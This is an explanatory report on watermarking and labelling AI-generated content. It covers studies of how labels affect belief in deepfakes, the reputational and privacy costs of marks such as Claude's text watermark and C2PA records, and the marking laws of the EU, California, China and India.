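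For text, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found in a representative sample of British adults that a label made a news article seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on an experiment with 1,601 Americans. This result does not necessarily mean that labels fail, because AI authorship does not make a good argument worse.

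A faked confession is different because it provides no evidence once viewers know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe, then had them rate his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second of three experiments, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 when a notice beforehand identified the video as a deepfake. A comparison group who could not hear the incriminating words averaged −0.29, so the warning removed only about 60% of the video's effect.

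Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that some participants may have treated the video as a clue in a fictional story, and each group in their experiment had fewer than 50 people. However, a later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, again found that a specific warning only partly reduced a deepfake's influence on judgements of guilt. False warnings also weakened the effect of real footage. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake notice on a real recording of the confession, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a notice.

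### Do unlabelled fakes gain credibility?

If people come to expect labels on AI content, they may trust anything without one. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 posts, half of them with AI images, and judged whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, half the AI images carried a label. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a "Misleading" label had almost the same effect.

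Seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019 on average. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs, which is arguably a benefit. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance, and they caution that the experiment was too small to settle the question.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the net effect on fakes. Suppose a platform labels a third of them, close to the rate for risky deepfakes in September, and take the uncertain increase of 0.011 at face value:

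⅓ × (−0.091) + ⅔ × 0.011 ≈ −0.023

Average belief in fakes would still fall slightly. With these effects, labelling would raise it only if the platform caught fewer than about 11% of the fakes. But the calculation treats every fake as equally harmful and equally widely seen, and the fakes that escape labels may be the ones whose makers tried hardest to deceive.

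## Costs to people whose work carries a mark

A label on a picture or text can change what people think of its creator, as well as what they believe about its content. Many people use AI for honest purposes, and a mark may harm their reputation or make them less anonymous.

### The reaction to Claude's watermark

After Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark in August 2026, many users cancelled their subscriptions, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. One wrote on Reddit that they had supplied the instructions, the decisions and "countless refinements", and that Claude was only the tool. Another user replied that the only reason to oppose watermarks was "to lie to people".

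Some of the anger was about quality. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defends the watermark, thinks many objectors assumed a mark must replace the best word with a worse one because they did not realise that a language model already chooses at random among likely words. Google's test on Gemini users resolves most of that concern, but not the concern about reputation, which depends on what readers conclude from a mark.

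In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick focuses on reputation. Masnick points to a five-point scale on which writers can declare how they used AI, whereas a watermark shows only whether they used it. Masnick expects people who dislike AI to use the watermark to attack writers who used AI reasonably. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), Todd Carpenter lists the AI tools used for a single article: speech transcription, Word's automatic corrections, fact-checking and critique by Claude, and a search with Gemini. Carpenter does not think any of these tools "wrote" the article in the usual sense.

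### How much editing leaves a mark

The radio host Erick Erickson complained that writing he had only asked Claude to proofread would now carry a mark indicating "that Claude did the work". GeekWire replied that his writing might not be marked, because light corrections leave little or no room for a watermark, as Anthropic also points out.

The green-list method gives a rough idea of the scale, although Claude's method is different. Suppose an essay has 800 tokens, and 40% of the tokens an AI chooses are green, compared with 25% of the tokens a person chooses.

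| What the AI did | Tokens it chose | Average z |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected small errors | 40 | 0.5 |
| Rewrote a quarter of the essay | 200 | 2.4 |
| Translated the whole essay | 800 | 9.8 |

At the threshold for a 1% false positive rate (a z of about 2.3), a detector would rarely flag the proofread essay, would flag about half of the partly rewritten essays, and would almost always flag the translation. Writers of the partly rewritten essays could not predict whether theirs would be flagged. Mowshowitz points out that writers can avoid the mark by asking Claude to find errors and then correcting the errors themselves. That suits a fluent writer like Erickson better than someone who needs help forming sentences.

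The signed credential that Anthropic attaches to a file records that Claude made or processed it, even if Claude did very little. Someone who asks Claude to convert their own photograph to another format could therefore receive the same credential as someone who asks for a new picture. A checking tool that displayed only "Claude" would mislead people viewing the photograph. The display would be at fault, because C2PA records can distinguish creating a file from editing it.

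### Second-language writers and disabled users

Translation and heavy rewriting matter most to people who work in a second language. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, cites a British Council estimate that they outnumber native English speakers by about four to one. Bologa also cites a Carnegie Mellon study in which AI cut graduate students' average writing time by 65% and improved their writing, with larger gains for those using English as a second language.

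Bologa imagines an analyst who spends a week on research and then asks AI to make the prose sound natural. The model may choose every word of the final version, so the watermark would be strong. It would correctly indicate that AI produced the wording, but an employer might wrongly conclude that the analyst had not done the work.

Masnick has the same concern about some disabled users. Someone who finds typing painful, for example, might dictate rough notes and have Claude turn them into a report. If an employer questioned the mark on the report, the person might have to reveal a disability they had kept private.

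Watermarks are fairer than early forensic detectors in one respect. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) cites a study in which seven detectors often classified essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, but correctly judged almost all those by native speakers. Watermark detection does not depend on writing style, so it should not single out second-language writers who use no AI. Those who do use AI still face the problem Bologa describes.

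### Whether Anthropic marks too much

In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), the internet law scholar Lilian Edwards defends Anthropic, arguing that readers' wrong conclusions are a problem of social norms and that the company has been open about how little a mark proves.

Masnick objects that Anthropic marks even text that Claude has merely cleaned up, which the EU's code does not require. Edwards answers that a law can exempt such text without forbidding companies from marking it. If companies could mark only text that was entirely AI-generated, the marks would do little to alert readers to AI involvement. Masnick accepts that separating cleaned-up text from generated text would be complicated. Edwards has the better argument, because a company that exempted edited text would have to judge how much of each request a person had written, and someone trying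 to avoid the mark could paste in a rough draft to qualify for the exemption.

Masnick is more convincing in questioning whether Anthropic lacks a durable way to limit the watermark to the EU, since OpenAI's regional launch shows that some limit is possible.

Masnick also argues that the EU's rule addresses a threat from deepfakes that never really materialised. The millions of sexualised images that Grok made are strong evidence against this, though marking would not have prevented them. The argument is stronger for text. Bologa notes that a fabricated photograph misleads people into believing an event happened, whereas the evidence in an analyst's report is equally good whoever chose the words.

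Edwards advises people not to use Claude for any part of a text if a Claude watermark would destroy their reputation. A novelist can reasonably follow that advice, but following it would deprive Bologa's analyst of a useful tool. Mowshowitz suggests that worried writers test their work before publishing it, but in December most still could not, because Anthropic limits its text detector to approved organisations. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark, told EUobserver he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Schools can apply for access, so a student could face an accusation based on a test they cannot repeat. At the very least, a school should show the student the result and let them request a second test.

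### Marks that name a model and records that name a person

Anthropic says that its file credentials, like its watermark, do not identify a user. Other marks and records can.

| Mark or record | What it names | How it could lead to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's text watermark | Claude | Only through other evidence, such as saved chats |
| Watermark with a different message for each user | An account | Through the company's list of accounts |
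| Basic Content Credential | A program or device | Through an unusual tool, or recorded times and places |
| Content Credential with an identity extension | A person or organisation | Directly, for anyone who opens the record |

Carpenter warns that text watermarks could become a surveillance tool, and attributes the arrest of Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor who leaked a secret report in 2017, to nearly invisible tracking dots on the printed pages. The Scholarly Kitchen article finds no sign that Anthropic traces users through its watermark, but alleges that the company put personalised tracking in its coding tools despite denying it. Even if a mark names only the model, investigators can use it to identify which company's records to request. This helps them find someone who makes abusive pictures, but a government could also use it against a dissident.

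The human rights group WITNESS supports provenance technology but worries about signed metadata. Its report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, explores the danger through imagined scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one about a documentary film-maker whose distributors require software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but her name is still attached to the file.

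She has used no AI, so a rule on marking AI output would not apply to her clip. The harm to her comes from the distributors' demand and the software's default setting, but laws that promote C2PA could make such software more common. WITNESS also warns that, without any change to the C2PA standard, a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work may carry a verified record.

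Removing the name may not be enough. In another scenario, a human rights organisation publishes war footage anonymously but signs its other work openly, using the same program. A hostile state compares the records and links the footage to the organisation, because few others in the region use that program. Depending on the tool, checking a file may also send the reader's internet address, approximate location and the time to an outside server. WITNESS objects that the C2PA specifications provide no way to consent to this or opt out. A checking service could make the query from its own server, which would hide the reader from the certificate authority but not from the service.

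C2PA offers some protection, because personal identity is an optional extension and programs can redact sensitive details. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously. For example, a photographer might want to prove a connection to Reuters without letting even Reuters identify who signed, so that no court could force the agency to reveal the name. These methods help only people whose software offers them, so software should leave out personal details unless the user chooses to add them.

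EU law does not require marks to name users. It requires AI output to be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", which a provider can achieve with a mark that names only its model. The EU's code also has a robustness measure, which Edwards quotes, that encourages companies to limit how often people can query their systems and to keep their threat assessments up to date. That measure is meant to protect marks from attack, so it would not have helped the film-maker.

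### Genuine work without a record

Some creators may suffer because their work has no mark. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment*, which lists possible harms from the standard, warns that buyers may pay different prices for content with and without records. This would disadvantage marginalised communities and small media outlets that lack the tools or cannot always use them safely. The film-maker would then have to choose between a record that might expose her and a lower price for footage without one.

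This disadvantage is still a prediction. Records are so rare on news images that a buyer who insisted on them would have almost nothing to choose from. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found no sign that labels on AI images reduce trust in genuine photographs. The disadvantage will become more likely if major publishers start signing most of their pictures.

Edwards fears that platforms' automatic moderation will treat the presence of a mark, or even its absence, as evidence that content is deceptive or unlawful. According to a 2026 UK parliamentary briefing that Edwards cites, no major platform had yet begun to filter content by watermark. If platforms start, the harm will come mainly from their rules, since a platform can respond to the same mark with a neutral label or an automatic ban.

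### Cheats who escape

In OpenAI's tests, the detector missed most marked texts after a quarter of the words were replaced. It is more than five times as likely to flag an honest user who leaves a marked text unedited as it is to flag a cheat who edits it this way. Worse, the cheat can then present the negative result as evidence of innocence.

Mowshowitz calls this the most serious concern, but expects it to be uncommon. Anyone can already run a text through the forensic detector Pangram and keep changing it until it passes, yet Mowshowitz sees almost nobody doing so. This is weak evidence, because people who evade a detector go unnoticed. Mowshowitz also argues that removing a mark shows intent to deceive and that other detectors may still catch the text. Edwards agrees that most ordinary users will not bother with removal tools. Watermarks could therefore still catch many careless cheats,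 provided schools never treat a negative result as proof that someone didn't cheat.

### When a signal becomes a verdict

Bologa, Carpenter and Edwards predict misuse by employers, publishers or courts, but none of them names anyone who has lost a job, a grade or a contract because of a text watermark. Few people outside the AI companies could test for Claude's mark in its first months, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of what will happen when more people can test for it.

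There is better evidence that AI use carries a stigma. The Polish Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk faced a backlash after saying she had asked a chatbot how to develop an idea "beautifully". She later said she used AI only for research. Her case did not involve a watermark, but it suggests how readers might treat a novelist whose work carried one.

Whether a mark is good evidence depends on the rule being enforced. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, some American judges require lawyers to disclose any AI help with a filing, while others want them to certify that they have checked the AI's material. A watermark is relevant evidence of undisclosed AI help, but it does not show whether anyone checked the citations. Earp and three colleagues argue similarly that in academic publishing, even a perfect watermark might be a poor guide to how much a person contributed intellectually.

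Universities have a serious problem with cheating. Bologa cites research at the University of Reading in which 94% of fully AI-written answers submitted to real exams went undetected. A university that bans all AI help can treat a strong watermark as evidence of a breach. If it allows help with language, it needs evidence about who did the thinking, such as notes, drafts or a conversation with the student about the argument.

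## Laws that require marking and labelling

Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text in 2026 because the EU had made marking a legal requirement. California, China and India also have marking laws, but they cover different media and divide responsibility differently among AI companies, platforms and users.

### What Article 50 requires of providers

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or altered. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, points out that this duty applies regardless of how capable the system is or what model it runs on. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people use the output in the EU.

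The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires the technical methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Robustness and interoperability mean much the same here as in Puccetti's study of text. But under the Commission's code of practice, a method is effective if people can get a result and understand it, and reliable if it accurately separates the company's output from other content.

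Providers must meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Some such qualification was unavoidable, because no watermark can resist every attacker. But it also lets a company with a weak mark argue that nothing better was available.

The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines would not require a mark for correcting grammar, reducing noise or slightly adjusting colours, but would require one for summarising a text, removing an object from a picture or altering a face. The Commission also excludes computer code, which is poorly suited to watermarking.

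### What Article 50 requires of deployers

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people about two kinds of content. One is deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a picture, recording or video is a deepfake only if it meets three tests:

- It closely resembles its subject.
- The subject exists, or plausibly could exist or have existed.
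- The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to its audience.

The picture of the flooded station would probably meet all three if a travel company published it as a news photograph. The same flood in a feature film probably would not, because cinema audiences expect special effects. When an evidently artistic or satirical work does contain deepfakes, deployers can disclose them in a way that does not spoil the work.

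The other kind is text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. Deployers do not have to label it if a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Checking only the spelling does not count. A newspaper whose editors check an AI-written article can print it without a label, but a website that publishes such articles automatically must label them. The exemption is reasonable because readers can hold a named editor responsible for mistakes. However, it is hard to enforce, since a careful review leaves no trace in the text and the Commission's code does not require publishers to document each review.

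Article 50 leaves a much larger gap for private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and spreads it on social media is not a deployer, so they don't have to label it. They become a deployer if they regularly earn money from doing this. Most people who used Grok to humiliate strangers would have had no labelling duty, although other laws may punish what they did.

### Dates, fines and regulators

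Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market before that date until 2 December to start marking their output. Providers of newer generators had to mark output from the day they launched. Deployers got no extra time to start labelling. Nobody has to mark or label content that they made available before August.

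A company that fails to mark AI-generated content can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount is the limit for large companies, and the lower amount is the limit for small and mid-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €60,000. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, compares these limits with those for violating the ban on intimate-image systems, which are more than twice as high.

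National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems built into very large platforms or search engines, and systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. It can inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems and accept binding promises to improve. If a company ignores its orders, the AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

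### The code of practice on marking

Article 50 does not name any marking technique. The detail is in the Commission's code of practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duties began.

Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that follow it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive evidence. Those that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, they may have to compare their methods with those in the code and answer more requests for information.

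Signatories must mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The European Commission accepts that in most cases no single technique can meet all four requirements. A signatory may later switch to one technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two together. It may also keep fingerprints or logs of its output, but these are not sufficient by themselves.

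Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, needs only a watermark, because the code treats such text as unable to carry metadata. C2PA's newest method can attach a signed record to plain text, but the record is so fragile that requiring it would add little. The watermark is compulsory only for text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. This leaves out most social media posts and many product reviews, which automated accounts can produce in huge numbers. The Commission expects the threshold to fall as methods improve.

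### Free detectors, with an exception for text

Each signatory must provide a free detector for every kind of mark it uses. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, journalists, researchers or schools. The public must be able to use the detector for any system whose output they may see.

The code also requires the company to delete each file immediately after a user checks it, and forbids using it for unrelated purposes. This reduces the risk to a journalist who checks a leaked photograph, though the journalist still has to trust the company to comply. The result must state, where possible, whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result with a hash of the file and the time of the check. If a school accused a student of using AI,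 the signed copy would help confirm which version of the essay the school had tested.

The code lets companies restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts because the results are less reliable, and Anthropic and OpenAI do so. The restriction is supposed to last only until better detectors become the state of the art, but the code gives no date, so the companies that benefit from the restriction are under little pressure to end it.

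If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise the old marks. If the company closes down, it must hand its detector to the authorities, because a bankruptcy could otherwise leave millions of marked pictures that nobody could check.

### Testing without a pass mark

Signatories must test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards. The tests must cover ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. For text, they must cover paraphrasing, replacing words, and translating into another language and back. Signatories must also test their marks against deliberate attempts to copy or remove them.

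The code sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. It calls for low error rates without defining "low", and companies may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The code lists word replacement as an ordinary change, so a regulator might fault OpenAI's detector for missing most passages after someone replaces a quarter of the words. OpenAI could answer that the requirement covers only what is technically feasible, and that no other company has shown it can do much better.

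A fixed threshold would probably have gone out of date quickly and might have been impossible to meet for short or technical text. But companies that choose their own tests can choose easy ones. The Commission could reduce this problem without a threshold by asking every signatory to publish detection rates measured after the same edits and at the same false positive rate. Outsiders could then compare the methods, which they cannot do with the results Mistral, Google and OpenAI have published so far.

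### One check for many companies

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that readers need not guess which one to use. They can choose how:

- **A standard connection** lets one checking tool send a file to several companies' detectors and interpret the answers.
- **A signpost** is an extra mark that anyone can read, and it names the detector to use.
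- **A shared detector** covers all the companies in a group, which other signatories must be able to join.
- **Another method** is acceptable if it works comparably well.

The signpost improves accuracy because it sends the file to a single detector, which avoids the false alarms that add up when a tool runs many. But a public mark is easy to find, and so probably easy to remove or fake. A tool should therefore use it only as a hint about which detector to run, never as proof of origin.

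Because each company can pick a different option, a universal checker may still have to support every option. The deadline will lead to useful tools only if the largest companies choose the same one.

### Labels that people can see

The second part of the code is for deployers, who cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark alone. Their label must contain the letters "AI", and the Commission offers free icons that add "generated" or "modified". In the Commission's user tests, icons with one of these words were easier to notice and understand.

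People must be able to see the label without clicking on anything. A notice hidden in a post's description, like many of those that researchers found on Instagram in September, would not be enough. Videos need the label at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio-only deepfake needs a spoken notice or a recognisable sound at the beginning. An art gallery can put the notice on the ticket or in a leaflet, and a filmmaker can put it in the credits.

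Article 50 does not require platforms to label content that others post. The code encourages them to preserve metadata and to offer labelling tools when users upload content. The Digital Services Act does not require very large platforms to label every AI image either.

### Who signed the code

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and about half of them were small, recently founded companies. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

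Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the open Flux image models, signed the part for providers. xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, ElevenLabs and Stability AI were not on the list of signatories. Article 50 still binds these companies, and some of them, including Adobe, already mark their output.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much content the code covers. OpenAI's signature affects billions of images a week, while many of the other signatories are advertising agencies, consultancies or local newspapers. The growth from 190 to 266 signatories matters less than the fact that xAI and Midjourney have not signed, because regulators will have to work out separately how each of those two companies complies.

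### Guidelines and early enforcement

The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began. The *EU AI Act Update* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that the guidelines are not binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. By 5 November, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) were available in 23 languages.

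National enforcement has also started slowly. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Poland's AI office as the EU's first fully established national AI enforcement body. It opened on 28 October, nearly three months after Article 50 took effect. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches or stop using a system, and fine them. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, had enforcement priorities on its agenda on 17 September.

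凤凰网's account of enforcement up to 2 December mentions no fines for missing marks, which is unsurprising because the grace period for most popular generators had only just ended. Regulators could begin with the companies that appeared to have no public detector when Indicator and WITNESS looked in August, because checking whether a detector exists takes far less expertise than measuring how well a watermark survives paraphrasing.

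### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942. In October 2025, Assembly Bill 853 moved the Act's starting date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers.

The Act applies to companies that create a generative system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it gives OpenAI no reason to extend its text watermark to American users. Covered companies have three main duties. They must embed a hidden disclosure that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must let users add a visible label. They must also offer a free public detector, which must not reveal personal information found in a file.

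In California, companies that license their systems must contractually require licensees to keep the marking function. If a company learns that a licensee has removed it, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours. California is stricter on this point than the EU code, which only encourages model developers to help the app companies that use their models.

But its penalties are much smaller. The state's attorney general or a local government lawyer can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that ignored one duty for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large developer could easily afford.

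The amendment's later duties address two problems that Article 50 leaves largely to voluntary action. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows recognised standards and show users what it reveals, and they must not knowingly strip it from files. If platforms comply, far more signed records should survive an upload than survived in the September tests. From the same date, sites that offer generative systems for download may not knowingly provide one that fails to add the required disclosures. This rule could affect hosts of open-weight models.

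From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must let users embed a record of origin in what they capture, and must turn this setting on by default. This would make genuine photographs easier to verify, and would also make privacy settings more important for people who never look at them, like the film-maker in WITNESS's scenario.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The US federal government has tried to limit state laws of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment.

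A marking law is a possible target, although California could reply that the required statement is short, factual and usually invisible. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Act's duties remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. The threat may still discourage other states from passing similar laws.

### China's labelling rules

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Article 50. Four government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

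Companies that generate content must add two kinds of label. They must put a visible or audible label on output that could confuse people, such as chatbot text, cloned voices and realistic faces. A hidden label in the file's metadata records that AI made the content, identifies the company that provided it and gives a reference number. A national standard sets out the details. For example, the text of a label on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, and an audio label can be a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

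Platforms have to check the metadata of what people upload and choose between three notices:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

Unlike a single "AI" label, the three notices show viewers how strong the evidence is. The third is the least reliable because forensic detectors perform badly on unfamiliar video.

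China also requires users to declare AI-generated content when they post it, and bans anyone from maliciously deleting, forging or hiding a label or supplying tools for doing so. However, a company may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The company must then keep a record of who asked for at least six months. This exception helps designers who need a clean image, but in a country with strict political censorship, the record could endanger a dissident.

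The rules require a hidden label in the metadata but only encourage watermarks, so stripping the metadata removes the label. They set no fines of their own, and officials punish breaches under existing internet laws.

### India's 2026 rules

India added marking duties to its rules for online intermediaries, such as social networks. The government published the amendment on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later. It applies to audio and visual content that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for real. It does not cover text alone or routine editing such as colour correction or compression.

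Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata or another record of origin, including a unique identifier, where technically feasible. They may not let users remove either. An earlier draft would have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the government dropped this after objections. The final rule is less restrictive for artists, but companies have to guess how large a label must be to count as prominent.

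Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label the upload if it is synthetic. The check matters because people who want to deceive will answer no. But like China's third notice, it is weak when a file carries no mark, because the platform then has little evidence to judge by.

India also combines marking with safety by design. Services that must mark content must also take reasonable technical measures to stop their tools from producing child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and certain other unlawful fakes. In the EU, separate articles impose these two duties and carry separate fines.

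A service that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. For a large social network, losing that protection could cost far more than California's penalty of $5,000 a day. The risk also gives companies a reason to remove lawful satire when they are unsure whether it breaks the rules, particularly because the amendment cut the time for obeying official removal orders from 36 hours to three.

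### How the four systems divide the work

For pictures, a global company could meet most of the European and Californian requirements with a watermark and a signed C2PA record that names the system, its version and the time. The company would still need visible labels for China and India.

| | Developers and app providers | Deployers | Platforms | Private users | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
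| EU | Providers mark all four media and make marks detectable; model developers may help voluntarily | Label deepfakes and unreviewed text on public matters | No general duty under Article 50 | No duty under Article 50 | Private deepfakes; under the code, text below 200 tokens |
| California | Large ones mark images, video and audio and offer a detector | No separate duty | From 2027, large ones read, show and preserve records | Can choose a visible label | Text; generators with a million users or fewer |
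| China | Add hidden metadata, and visible labels where people could be confused | Same duties as other users | Check uploads and show one of three notices | Declare AI content and leave labels intact | Metadata is easy to strip; watermarks are optional |
| India | Services label realistic audio and visual content and embed a record | Same duties as other users | Large social networks collect and check declarations | Declare synthetic uploads on large networks | Text; unmarked files are hard to check |

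All four laws are hardest to apply to someone who runs an open-weight model at home, switches off its marking and posts a fake video of a flood. If they do it for personal reasons, Article 50 places no duty on them. California's law may bind the site that supplied the model, but not the person who altered it. China and India require the poster to declare the video as synthetic. Someone trying to deceive people will not do so, but the false declaration still gives the platform a clear reason to act against the account once somebody exposes the video.

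The EU could copy that duty by requiring large platforms to ask uploaders whether realistic content is synthetic. This would require no new technology. It would catch few people determined to deceive, but it would reach the many private users who share AI pictures without meaning to mislead anyone, whom Article 50 now leaves out.
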